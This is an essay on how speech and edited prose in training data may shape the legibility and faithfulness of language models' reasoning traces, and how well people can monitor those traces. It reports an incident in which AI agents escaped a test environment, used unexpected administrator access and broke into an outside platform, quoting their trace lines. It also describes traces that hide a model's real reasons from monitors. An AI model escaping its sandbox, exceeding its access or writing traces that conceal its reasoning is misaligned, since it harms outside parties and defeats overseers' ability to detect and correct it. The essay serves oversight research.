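# How spoken and written training data shape the reasoning that language models show

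## Speech transcripts, edited prose and the reasoning a model shows

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Most of that text is writing that someone revised before publishing, such as news reports, textbooks and encyclopedia articles. A smaller share is transcripts of speech, in which people hesitate, correct themselves and think aloud. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, and the people responsible for a model's safety read this reasoning to learn what the model is doing.

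It is still unclear whether training on more speech would make the reasoning a model shows easier or harder to read. Nobody appears to have trained matched models on spoken and written versions of the same material and compared how readable their reasoning was. The evidence therefore has to come from related work in linguistics and psychology, and from experiments on training data and voice models.

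### One argument in three forms

In the invented passages below, a librarian works out on which day her library should close. A verbatim transcript records every word and hesitation:

> Okay, so, um, Wednesday? The, the van's out on Wednesdays anyway. But no, the schools come then. So Sun- so Monday. Monday's the quietest, I think, well, the quietest of what's left. Yeah. Close on Mondays.

A clean transcript of the same speech leaves out the hesitations and repeats, along with anything the speaker corrected:

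> Wednesday? The van's out on Wednesdays anyway. But no, the schools come then. So Monday. Monday's the quietest of what's left. Close on Mondays.

Later she writes the advice up for the town council and revises it before sending it. The result is edited prose, in which readers see the outcome and none of the drafting:

> The library should close on Mondays. Its budget allows it to open only six days a week, and it should close on the day that turns away the fewest readers. Monday has the fewest visitors of any day without school visits.

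| | Verbatim transcript | Clean transcript | Edited paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of discovery | Kept | Mostly kept | Lost: the conclusion comes first |
| Doubt | Kept ("I think") | Lost | Lost |
| Abandoned options | Wednesday, with reasons for and against; perhaps Sunday | Wednesday, with reasons for and against | None by name; the school visits survive as a condition |
| Stated premises | Neither the budget nor the rule for choosing | Neither | Both |

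Only the edited paragraph would let a stranger check the argument. When speaking, the librarian left out the budget and the rule about turning away the fewest readers, presumably because they were obvious to everyone in the room. But the paragraph doesn't show a council member that she tried Wednesday first or ranked the days from memory, or whether she looked up the visitor figures before writing.

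The verbatim transcript also has gaps. "Sun-" might be an option she rejected in half a second or a slip of the tongue, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

### What transcribers and editors remove

Linguists call the interruptions in the verbatim passage disfluencies. *Phonetic Consequences of Speech Disfluency* (Shriberg, 1999) illustrates four kinds. A filled pause is an "um" or "uh", and a repetition is a doubled word like the librarian's "the, the". In a self-repair, the speaker replaces something she has said or begun to say, as with Sunday and Monday. In a false start, she drops the sentence and begins a different one, as in "It's fir- I could get it where I work". *Adversarial Training For Low-Resource Disfluency Correction* (2023), a paper on software that removes disfluencies, defines a false start as abandoning a chain of thought. That definition is a claim about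 the speaker's mind, which a transcript may not settle, because a mere change of wording can look the same on the page.

Shriberg gives a disfluency rate of 5–10% per word for natural English conversation, compared with under 1% when people talk to a computer within a tightly limited task. Most disfluencies begin with the words the speaker will replace (the reparandum), followed by an optional editing phase such as "I mean" or "uh", and then the repair. Deleting the reparandum and the editing phase leaves a fluent sentence. In the librarian's case, the clean transcript lost "So Sun-" and also "the quietest, I think, well", which held her only expression of doubt. The procedure deletes words based on their position in the sentence, so it removes doubts as well as slips of the tongue.

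Shriberg's scheme adapts Levelt's (1983) analysis of spontaneous self-repairs. Levelt explained these repairs by assuming that speakers continuously parse their own speech, inner as well as spoken, and stop when they notice trouble. Even a verbatim transcript misses some of that trouble, though the recording can hold a trace of it. Shriberg found that in about 2% of cases where speakers repeated "the" or "I", the first copy ended with the mouth already moving towards a word other than the one that followed the repetition. A speaker might say "the", start to shape a *d*, stop, and then say "the cat". She takes these as almost certain cases of someone catching a wrong word before saying it.

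How much a clean transcript removes depends on the occasion. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared verbatim and clean transcripts of the same audio using word error rate, which counts the words one must add, delete or change to turn one text into the other. The two versions differed by 3.7% for TED talks and 12.1% for meetings. By construction they shared every content word, so they differed only in style, which here means fillers, repeats, cut-off words and abandoned beginnings.

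Someone who downloads a transcript often cannot tell which transcription convention it follows. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings with inconsistent transcripts, and according to Wagner and colleagues it may write down a hesitation, skip it or invent one, depending on the surrounding sound. Vendors of commercial dictation software increasingly choose deliberately whether to keep hesitations. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested systems on people reading from a script and found that ElevenLabs' clean-up setting cut the surplus words in its transcripts from 8.1% to 1.4%. Such settings remove self-corrections as well as fillers like "um".

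Revision changes more than fluency. Linguists describe the larger difference as one of register, a variety of language tied to a situation of use. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad use the situation to explain the language. People in a conversation are present together and respond to each other, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and uses few of these. Both registers contain pronouns and nouns, but in different proportions. People who share a situation can also leave most of it unstated, as with the librarian's budget.

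"Speech" and "writing" are therefore rough labels, since a sermon may go through several drafts and a text message may not be revised at all. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study that sorted web text by register before training models on it, describes its "Spoken" class as interviews and speeches. Much of that class is probably closer to the clean transcript above than to the verbatim one, and some is probably closer to the council paragraph.

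### Where visible reasoning comes from, and why people read it

Developers first train a model on this text in pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, they show it worked examples or reward it for good results until it behaves as an assistant or a reasoner. Most models do all this in text, though audio-native models take in or produce speech directly. A model's visible reasoning, also called a trace or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer, as distinct from the answer itself. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that post-training optimises traces largely for whether the final answer is correct, with readability as a by-product.

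Overseers read traces because they have few other ways to see what a model is doing. A model works out its own strategies during training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls these strategies "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with many signatories, treats this opacity as the source of many of the risks that AI agents pose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the trace can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, during tests run without trace monitors, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the company's current monitors would have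 alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The advantage is fragile, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The traces from that incident also fit poorly into the categories of speech and prose, and their nearest human equivalent is probably a private notebook. One agent, finding that it had administrator access after all, wrote "Earlier assumed not due UI." Another, considering an attack on an outside company, wrote "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." These lines show self-correction and doubt, but without the fillers of conversation or the connected sentences of edited prose.

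### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

People who call a trace "readable" or "transparent" may mean any of several properties. Legibility is how easily a reader who knows the language can follow the trace without outside help. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a person or program reading the model's output can detect something of interest, such as cheating.

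Legibility is the most superficial of these. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count a trace as legible if a person can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. They also found that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, occasionally switches to Chinese whatever language the user wrote in. Someone who reads only English then can't follow the trace, though it may contain every step, and a monitoring program that reads Chinese could still check it. Conversely, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Google DeepMind calls the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon legible and informative, yet finds the model harder to monitor than earlier ones.

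Some traces go beyond a change of language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* describes DeepSeek-R1 and two other models mixing nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning and then giving coherent answers. The size of the effect is uncertain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original, so some of the gibberish may come from how a company runs the model.

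Suppose the librarian asks a model which day to close and mentions that the mayor likes Mondays. The model picks Monday because of the mayor but writes a trace about visitor numbers. The trace is legible but unfaithful. A monitor could still check its arithmetic, but a monitor looking for deference to the mayor would find no sign of it in the trace. Davies and Bearman call this post-hoc rationalisation, and they describe two other ways a trace can mislead: the words may give the model room to compute something else, or they may carry a hidden code. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appeared faithful but remained hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

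Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set these properties along a chain that runs from the model's internal computation, through the trace and the answer, to a monitor's verdict. They distinguish four:

- *Reasoning visibility*: whether anyone outside gets to see the trace at all.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: whether the trace reflects the internal computation.
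- *Mechanistic localizability*: whether researchers can isolate a compact part of the network that causes the behaviour.
- *Behavioral monitorability*: whether a particular monitor detects the target property better than a simple baseline does, on cases held back for the test.

Two experiments show the links failing separately. In one, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model examined computer code for security flaws. Li and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with the step where the trace identifies a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step was related to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models, acting as the monitor, then graded the analyses using the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. It matched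 the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In one case the model argued that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this, but the human experts did not, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The problem was the jury's ability to judge the analyses, which a more faithful trace would not have improved.

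The other experiment used multiple-choice questions with an added remark that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified, in all 22 cases, whether the model had switched to the expert's option. But the monitor knew the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final choice did equally well, so the reasoning trace added nothing measurable. About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, but it remains unverified whether those mentions faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. Seven attempts to find where in the network the remark took effect all failed.

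The samples are small and the models are not the latest. Stronger monitors may well do better on the security task, as Li and colleagues expect. The distinction would still hold, because a monitor can succeed by using the answer without detecting anything about the reasoning.

Li and colleagues also distinguish the raw trace from the summary that a company may publish in its place. They warn that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this, but the librarian's "I think" was lost in a very similar way before it reached the council.

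Whether a reader misses such things depends on what the reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues note that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that a change of direction in a trace makes the text harder to follow but is also a sign of exploration. That sign can be useful to an overseer.

### Three views

One view is that speech reveals more of a person's reasoning than edited prose does, because a transcript of someone thinking aloud preserves the order of their thoughts, their doubts and the options they rejected, which revision removes. Training a model on more verbatim speech, including think-aloud protocols (a research method in which people say what they are thinking during a task), would then give it more examples of reasoning in progress to imitate.

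One view is that edited prose reveals more than speech, because a writer revising for strangers has to state premises that a speaker can leave unsaid when listeners share the same situation. On this view, a model trained mainly on edited prose would produce reasoning that an outsider can check, even if it showed little about the order in which the steps arose.

One view is that post-training determines the form of a model's reasoning trace, because it rewards the answer and the trace takes whatever form helps the model earn that reward. If so, the balance of speech and writing in the pretraining data would have only a slight effect on the traces overseers read.

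Whether a model's reasoning should read more like speech or edited prose depends partly on whether overseers should want the history of a conclusion or its justification. It also depends on empirical questions. Do people's hesitations mark the points where their reasoning changes direction, or mostly trouble finding a word? Do readers catch more errors when they follow the path to a conclusion or when they check a list of premises? If a model picks up habits of speech or prose from pretraining, how much of them remains after developers reward it for right answers?

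## The case that speech records reasoning and edited prose removes it

Most of the worked solutions that a model reads in pretraining are summaries that people wrote after solving the problem. A model that imitates them may learn how to present a solution without learning how to find one. Jason Wei made this argument while at OpenAI to explain how its 2024 model o1 differed from earlier models. In his lecture slides, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, he contrasts most reasoning on the internet with the inner "stream of thought" that developers want from a model. His sample of such a stream includes the line "No that approach won't work, let me try something else". In a post on X about o1, he gave maths homework solutions as an example of the usual material, because people do the real work elsewhere. He also guessed, without measuring it, that o1's reasoning spreads new information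 more evenly over its words than ordinary web text does.

The order of a text matters because a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every word it writes, however hard that word is to get right. Wei asks his audience to imagine being a chatbot that must start typing the moment it sees a question, such as the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8. Someone with a pencil gets 22 inside the outer brackets, cubes it to 10,648, divides by 8 to get 1,331 and squares that to reach 1,771,561. Many published solutions state the answer first and explain it afterwards. A model that copies this habit has to produce 1,771,561 before it has written any of the steps, so it must either guess or do all the arithmetic internally, where no overseer can read it, and the steps it writes afterwards justify an answer it has already given.

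The complaint that edited prose removes reasoning applies mainly to hard problems. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), textbook solutions in high-school algebra show the process that produced them, because solving such a problem consists of writing those lines in that order. Solutions to complex problems omit this process. A difficult proof may start with a seemingly arbitrary quantity that the author found only after several failed attempts.

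Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, extend the argument from solutions to all writing. Their premise is that every text results from its author's thinking, most of which never reaches the page. A judge's opinion states a conclusion concisely, though the judge may have recalled several precedents and weighed the social consequences before reaching it. Another of their examples is an algebra lemma whose entire published proof is that it follows immediately from the definitions. They had a language model write out the thoughts that might have come before that sentence. The model restated the definitions, worked through both parts of the lemma, wrote "Wait, does this really follow from the definitions?" and ended with a decision to call the proof trivial. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, likewise describe web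 text as the "compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process".

Both groups found that training on such reconstructed thoughts raised test scores. The higher scores are weak evidence about what the human authors were thinking, though, because a model generated the reconstructions.

### Scientific papers and rewritten solutions

The biologist Peter Medawar made much the same complaint about scientific papers in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), a talk for the BBC. He accepted that papers generally get their facts right, but said that the typical paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. It presents the results without comment and leaves their interpretation to the discussion section, as if the scientist had gathered the facts with no expectations. In practice, Medawar argued, scientists start with an expectation, which determines which experiments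 they run and which observations they count as relevant.

Medawar's scientists hid their reasoning by saving the interpretation for the end, and the librarian's paragraph for the town council hid hers by putting the conclusion first, so either order can lose the history of how a conclusion was reached. Medawar wanted scientists to put the discussion first and admit that their hypotheses began as guesses. Writers can do both, and he did not recommend speech as the remedy. A recording might not have captured what he thought was missing, either. He believed that hypotheses arrive "along uncharted by-ways of thought", so a scientist talking aloud at the crucial moment might have had only the guess to report.

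Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried a reform of this kind on mathematics in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They asked experienced competition solvers to write solutions to 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. The team then revised the solutions three times. First they added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then a section for trying out special cases. Finally, they noticed that people usually write a solution after solving the problem and put conclusions before the supporting steps, so they rearranged the steps into the order someone might discover them in.

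They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems:

| Training material | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human solutions, four versions | 3.9–5.5% |
| Conversational "thinking" written by an ordinary model | 12.3% |
| 50 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview | 19.3% |
| The same traces without their ten commonest phrases of the "but wait" kind | 18.7% |
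| 50 QwQ traces that reach a wrong answer | 21.2% |

For comparison, a larger model without reasoning training scored 11.7%. The human solutions did badly in every version, even with the steps in order of discovery. This counts against the view that models mainly lack examples of people's real thinking.

A defender of speech can reply that the solvers wrote their thoughts down rather than being recorded at work, and that other people's ideas about good reasoning shaped the revisions. Du and colleagues suspect that the mix of individual writing styles also made the set hard to learn from. They measured whether the model's answers were correct, not whether an overseer could follow its reasoning.

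In the other rows, traces with wrong answers taught the model as well as correct ones did, which fits Wei's idea that a model needs to see the path to an answer. But the conversational wording contributed almost nothing. For the second row, the team told an ordinary model to think aloud and use phrases like "Hmm, let me see...", and training on thousands of the resulting solutions left the model about level with the larger one. Deleting such phrases from the QwQ traces did little harm. If speech does teach a model to reason more openly, it probably does so through the exploration it records rather than through its conversational phrases.

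### What conversation contains more of

The best-known evidence involving actual speech comes from the linguist Douglas Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). Biber took 481 English texts from 23 genres, including phone calls, sermons, letters and academic articles, and counted 67 features in each, such as pronouns, passives and types of clause. He converted the counts to rates per thousand words so that he could compare long and short texts. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of features that rose and fell together.

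This multidimensional analysis produced a few dimensions, each with its own set of features. Some dimensions have two opposing sets, and a text rich in one tends to be poor in the other. To place a text on such a dimension, Biber measured how many standard deviations each feature's frequency was above or below its average for the whole collection. He then added up the results for one set and subtracted the results for the other. He named the dimensions last, by interpreting the features that the statistics had already grouped.

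Biber called the first dimension "involved versus informational production". Nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives gather at the informational end. The involved end has "I" and "you", contractions and questions, and also several features that look like traces of reasoning:

| Feature | Conversation, per 1,000 words (approximate) | Academic prose, per 1,000 words (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
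| Verbs of thought ("think", "know", "guess") | 35 | 13 |
| "Because" | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Hedges ("sort of", "maybe") | 2 | 0.2 |
| Discourse particles ("well", "anyway") | 7 | almost none |

Face-to-face conversation scores about +35 on this dimension and academic prose about −15. Transcripts of conversation therefore contain many more places where a speaker marks a claim as a personal belief, weakens it or gives a reason for it.

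Biber attributed the frequent use of "I think" and "because" in conversation to speakers' purpose, which is often to interact more than to convey information, and to their lack of time to plan or edit. He did not attribute it to people reasoning more openly when they talk. "I think" can soften a request as well as express doubt. Academic prose also connects claims with words such as "therefore" and "however" much more often than conversation does, so a low count of "because" doesn't mean that academics give few reasons.

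The dimension also does not cleanly separate speech from writing. Personal letters score about +20, slightly above interviews and far above prepared speeches, at about +2. The high-scoring genres are informal and unplanned. For anyone choosing training data, this means a collection of private letters might be closer to conversation than some of the "Spoken" class in *Register Always Matters*.

### "Because" as support for a claim

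The tenfold difference in "because" needs a closer look, since the word has more than one use. It introduces a cause in "the lights are on because he's home", but evidence in "he's home, because the lights are on", where the lights are the speaker's grounds for believing that he is there. Eve Sweetser's *From Etymology to Pragmatics* (1990) makes this distinction and adds a third use, in which the clause gives the speaker's reason for speaking, as in "Are you busy, because I need a lift".

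Studies of conversation suggest that speakers often use because-clauses to support a claim. In *Grammar in Interaction* (1993), Cecilia Ford found that speakers in recorded American conversations put their because-clauses after the claim, often when they had apparently finished and the listener had not yet agreed. Holger Diessel and Katja Hetterle (2011) compared causal clauses across languages and concluded that speakers commonly use them to back up a statement that the listener may doubt or not understand.

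A "because" that introduces evidence is especially useful to an overseer. If a speaker says that someone is home because the lights are on, a listener can ask whether the lights are on a timer. In a trace full of such clauses, an overseer could see what the model was apparently relying on and where to start checking. However, Biber counted every "because" together, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the difference between speech and writing comes from clauses that give evidence and how much from clauses that give causes.

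The same example also counts against the idea that speech preserves the order of thought. The speaker presumably saw the lights first and then inferred that he was home, but stated the conclusion before the evidence. Wei objects to the same order in written solutions. Ford's findings raise another difficulty. If people often add their reasons because a listener seems unconvinced, then some of the reasoning shown in conversation depends on having a listener, and a model working through a problem on its own doesn't have one.

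### What an editor deletes from a repair

Self-repairs are a more direct record of someone changing course. Levelt, whose analysis underlies Shriberg's scheme, collected self-repairs from Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots joined by lines so that a listener could draw them. One speaker said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue."

In "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue", the speaker first identifies a dot by its position, then says two more words and stops. After the "uh", the speaker goes back to "from", identifies the dot by its colour instead and completes the instruction. An editor would delete "left again to, uh, from", which leaves "Go from pink again to blue."

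The edited line is a better instruction, and someone drawing the pattern loses nothing. But it doesn't show that the speaker almost described the route differently, or that the correction came only after a short delay. If a model wrote the trace, the deleted words might be the ones that help an overseer judge how secure the answer is.

Levelt classified 959 spoken repairs, and in only about one in a hundred the speaker abandoned the message to say something different. In most of the others, the speaker corrected a wrong word, made the wording more precise, or hesitated without visibly changing anything. The speakers were describing a pattern in plain view, which left little room for second thoughts, and people who have to choose or calculate would probably change their minds more often. Still, most of what an editor removed from these recordings was trouble with wording. Counts of repairs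 alone can't show whether people's hesitations track real uncertainty, which is a question for psychology.

### What models have to learn from

Language models learn from very little unscripted talk, which matters if such talk is the better record of reasoning. In the Guardian essay *AI learns language from skewed sources*, Schneier and Palmer (2026) point out that models learn from writing and from the speech in films and television, most of which is scripted. Models have minimal access to face-to-face conversation, although it makes up most of the language people produce. Schneier and Palmer compare this to the skew in surviving Latin. Cicero wrote a tenth of the Latin that survives and accounts for 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which has led modern readers to think that Romans in general cared about the republic more than they may have.

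Correcting the imbalance would be difficult. The essay mentions a startup that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but doing this on a large scale would raise serious privacy problems.

Schneier and Palmer worry mainly that people may start to talk and think like the machine-written text they read. They make no claim about models' reasoning traces, and their essay supports the case for speech only on the narrower point of what the training data leave out. They regret that machine text loses the "meanders, interruptions and leaps of logic" that convey emotion between people. An overseer might learn something from a meander in a reasoning trace, but a leap of logic would be unwelcome there because it leaves out a step.

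Some teachers also observe that people often find out what they think by writing it or saying it. This means that part of an author's reasoning happens in the drafts, and an early draft with its crossings-out may show a change of mind as well as a recording of speech could. Published prose leaves out both the drafts and the conversation.

### What a speech-heavy model should do

Anyone who holds this view should expect several things of a model that learned from a great deal of unscripted speech:

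- Its traces should name the options it considered and dropped, with the reasons, as the librarian did with Wednesday.
- It should hedge more, and the hedges should fall on the steps that are more likely to be wrong. If they fall anywhere at all, the model has only picked up a way of talking.
- Verbatim transcripts should have a stronger effect than clean transcripts of the same recordings, which keep fewer of the doubts and corrections.
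- The benefit should be largest on hard problems, since written solutions to easy ones already show the working.

The model will probably also have the weaknesses of conversation, so its traces might include every change of direction but leave out a premise, such as the library's budget.

The closest existing result isn't encouraging. *Register Always Matters* reports that a small model trained only on the "Spoken" class did worse on standard tests than models trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion pieces. But those tests scored which answer the model chose, and the class contains little casual conversation, so the result doesn't directly test any of the four predictions.

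Wei's own example, o1, is a bigger problem for the view. The model produces the stream of thought that he found missing from the internet, but OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* attributes o1's way of reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and developers reward the ones that work. Wei may well be right about what written solutions lack, but a developer could supply it without recorded speech.

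## The case that edited prose makes reasons easier to check

A speaker who stated every premise would be tedious, because a listener usually knows most of the background and can ask about the rest. An overseer reading a model's trace is much like a stranger reading a transcript, who lacks the background and can't ask about it. The argument for edited prose is therefore that models should learn to reason from text written for strangers.

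### A reason given in conversation

Biber and Gray (2011), in *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?*, quote a remark from conversation: "She married him because Clinton's father died before Clinton was born." The speaker gives a reason and marks it with "because". A stranger who wants to check it must still supply at least four things:

- "She" is Clinton's mother, and "him" is a later husband.
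- She married this man after Clinton's father died.
- A widow with a baby has some need that a husband would meet.
- That need decided the matter, rather than her feelings for the man.

The other people in the conversation probably knew the first two and found the third too obvious to mention, but the argument depends on it. A reader who assumes that she needed money will check a different argument from one who assumes that she wanted a father for the boy.

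A biographer writing for strangers might put it like this (the passage is invented):

> Clinton's father died before Clinton's birth. His mother did not want her son to grow up without a father, and this was her main reason for marrying again.

Someone checking this passage has much less to fill in. The biographer makes clear who married and in what order, and now states the motive as a claim that letters or interviews could contradict. Like the speaker, the biographer doesn't explain how anyone knows the motive.

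Listeners who share the background can check spoken reasons quite strictly. In an essay that the teachers' magazine fforum excerpted in 1981, the scholar Walter Ong describes how a chief of the Annang people in Nigeria used to judge property disputes, such as an argument about where someone had planted yams. The chief heard both sides, cited a few proverbs and gave his verdict. According to the chief's son, nobody was satisfied unless the proverbs fitted the case. An outsider reading a full transcript would still have to work out why those proverbs settled the dispute.

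### Chafe, Ochs and Olson on the difference

The linguist Wallace Chafe called speech fragmented and writing integrated, and he traced the differences between them to how people produce each. People talk at about three words a second. *Should Computers Write Spoken Language?* (1980) describes speech as a series of "idea units" of about six words each, often joined only by "and". Writing is much slower, so writers have attention to spare for fitting one idea inside another.

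His 1981 article in fforum illustrates this with two samples from one person. Talking about a course, the person said "It's just a seminar. It's tangential to reality." A listener has to guess whether the second remark follows from the first. In an essay, the person wrote that critics had used George Eliot's failure to write realistic novels "as evidence of the impossibility of the realistic undertaking itself". The words "as evidence of" show the reader which claim the critics thought supported the other.

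In *Integration and involvement in speaking, writing, and oral literature*, Chafe (1982) attributed his second contrast, between involvement and detachment, to the audience. Listeners agree with or contradict speakers as they talk, while writers have to produce text that will make sense to someone reading it later and elsewhere.

He also thought that speakers worry less about whether what they say is ultimately true, and try ideas "on for size". One speaker began "I think if I had gotten the police" and concluded that the stolen things would probably have come back. The sentence hedges twice and doesn't explain how the police would have helped. A writer in the same collection claimed that "all puppet heads are specifically good or evil", so that the struggle between them is "constantly clear". The writer shows no doubt, but states a premise that a reader could refute by finding one morally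 ambiguous puppet.

Elinor Ochs, another linguist, focused on whether people had planned their wording. In *Planned and unplanned discourse* (1979), she suggested that people who haven't planned rely more on language skills they learned in their first three or four years of life. They use short, simple structures, repeat themselves, and let the situation show what "this" or "here" refers to. A model's reasoning trace is hard to classify as planned or unplanned, because the model writes it but can't go back and revise it before continuing.

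The psychologist David Olson made the strongest version of the claim, which is that speech depends on its context and writing does not. *What is Said and What is Meant in Speech and Writing* (1982) makes the related claim that the speaker's intention takes priority over the exact words in ordinary talk, while the exact words take priority in reading and writing. If a friend misspeaks, we usually respond to what the friend meant. Overseers can't safely read a model's reasoning trace that way, because they may fill a gap with a step the model never took.

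Chafe's 1980 paper includes a small test of these ideas on computer output. He noticed that the messages on his terminal were written but arrived in real time, like talk, and wondered whether people would prefer them in a more spoken style. One message said that a command now set the ownership of queued files correctly, "so that" a second command would remove them. Chafe rewrote it as a friendly exchange that gives one fact at a time and includes the question "That clear?" In his version, the first command shows who owns the files and the second can get rid of them. The rewrite omits the link between ownership and removal, as well as the hint that something had been wrong before. A user whose files wouldn't delete could have found the likely cause in the original message.

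Chafe wanted to make users more comfortable, and he called for research into whether the spoken style would help. His rewrite is one example by one linguist, but he dropped a causal step while trying to convey the same information, as supporters of edited prose would expect.

### Genre and grammar

Deborah Tannen, a linguist at Georgetown University, objected that many of these comparisons set casual conversation beside expository prose, so the differences may come largely from the genre rather than the medium. In *The myth of orality and literacy* (1982), she argued that what matters is how far people focus on each other or on the content. In *Oral and literate strategies in spoken and written narratives* (1982), she compared spoken and written stories and found supposedly oral features in the written ones too.

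According to Maisto (2025), in *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM*, Tannen attributed dependence on context to genre but accepted one difference due to the medium, which is that speakers can hold an account together with tone of voice and gesture, while writers need words. For example, a speaker can say "he" and point at a man, whereas a writer has to identify him first. A model trained on transcripts gets the word "he" but not the gesture that shows who is meant.

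If Tannen is right, a developer who wants explicit reasoning doesn't need to avoid all speech. Lectures and expert testimony focus on content, and their speakers often address people who don't know the subject. Training on these may well do more than training on informal letters to get a model to state its premises.

Michael Halliday objected that linguists had judged speech by a grammar designed for writing. In passages quoted in *Speech as Product* (Elbow, 2010), he argues that writing packs many content words into simple clauses, while speech spreads fewer of them over an intricate network of clauses. Turning verbs into nouns can hide how the parts of a claim relate. His example is "Youth protest mounted", which could mean that more young people protested or that the same ones protested more.

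UEFAP's *Lexical density*, a guide to academic English, gives a written and a spoken version of a sentence about a government that worries about how unions will respond to it. The written version refers to "its move to impose proper behaviour on unions", so a reader can't tell whether the government has already made its move. The spoken version is clearer because it uses "if it tries to make them behave properly", where the "if" shows that the attempt may or may not happen.

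Biber and Gray's counts support Halliday on grammar. They compared 4.2 million words of American conversation with about 3 million words of research articles and found roughly twice as many dependent clauses in the conversation, including more clauses with "because" and "if". Academic writers used long noun phrases instead. In *Challenging stereotypes about academic writing* (2010), they concluded that this compressed style is less explicit in meaning than a style built from clauses. Experts can read it quickly, but novices have to infer the relations it leaves out.

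So researchers writing for colleagues leave things unsaid for much the same reason that friends do in conversation. The case for edited prose is therefore strongest for writing aimed at outsiders, such as textbooks and the librarian's advice to her council, and much weaker for research articles.

Revision can also remove reasons outright. Elbow reproduces a student's draft on obscenity law, which reads like someone talking, and the student's revision of it:

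| | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | People call the country free when it is not | The United States does not truly have freedom of expression |
| Stated reasons | There are laws against obscenity; nobody can say what obscenity is; it may do no harm | Censoring obscene material limits freedom |
| Concession | Some censorship may be necessary | None |
| Premises a checker must supply | A law needs a definable target; the state should ban only what does harm; obscenity is not one of the necessary cases | Any limit on expression means that people do not truly have it |

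The revision is easier to check because it gives one reason, and a reader can quickly name the missing premise and dispute it. But it is easier partly because the student deleted the two more interesting reasons. The student also cut the admission that some censorship may be necessary, which a reader could have used against the premise that remains. Both versions are written, so the example is about revision and not directly about speech. It suggests that when prose is easy to check, the writer may have kept only the part of the argument that was easy to state.

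### Explaining the same material aloud and in writing

An experiment on students comes closer to holding the content constant. Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2020), in *Learning by explaining orally or in written form?*, gave 115 students one linguistically simple text and one complex text. Some students explained the texts aloud to an imaginary peer, some explained them in writing, and a control group only recalled the content. The three groups did about equally well on the simple text, but on the complex text the speakers understood the material best, followed by the writers and then the control group.

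The experiment was about what people learn by explaining, whereas an overseer needs to find errors in someone else's explanation, so the advantage of speaking for comprehension doesn't show that a transcript would be easier to check. The written explanations also aren't very good examples of edited prose, since students in an experiment are unlikely to revise their work as an author would before publication. Lachner and Neuburg report in *Learning by writing explanations* that students who write explanations tend to neglect cohesion, the links that show how one sentence bears on the next. Writing gives people a chance to add those links, but they don't always do so.

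### Reasons that come after the conclusion

A critic can reply that explicit reasons are worth little if the writer invented them after reaching the conclusion. Chafe observed that writers can change their text before anyone sees it, "whereas speakers can't hide what they have said". A writer who reached a conclusion by guesswork or favouritism therefore has time to find a respectable argument for it.

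For some purposes, it doesn't matter if a reason was invented after the conclusion. If the librarian's paragraph shows that closing on Mondays turns away the fewest readers, the council can check the visitor figures, and the recommendation is sound even if she thought of the argument last. An invented reason also gives a checker something definite to refute, but that helps only if the checker can judge the reason. In Li and colleagues' security experiment, the jury of models accepted a clearly stated step that human experts rejected.

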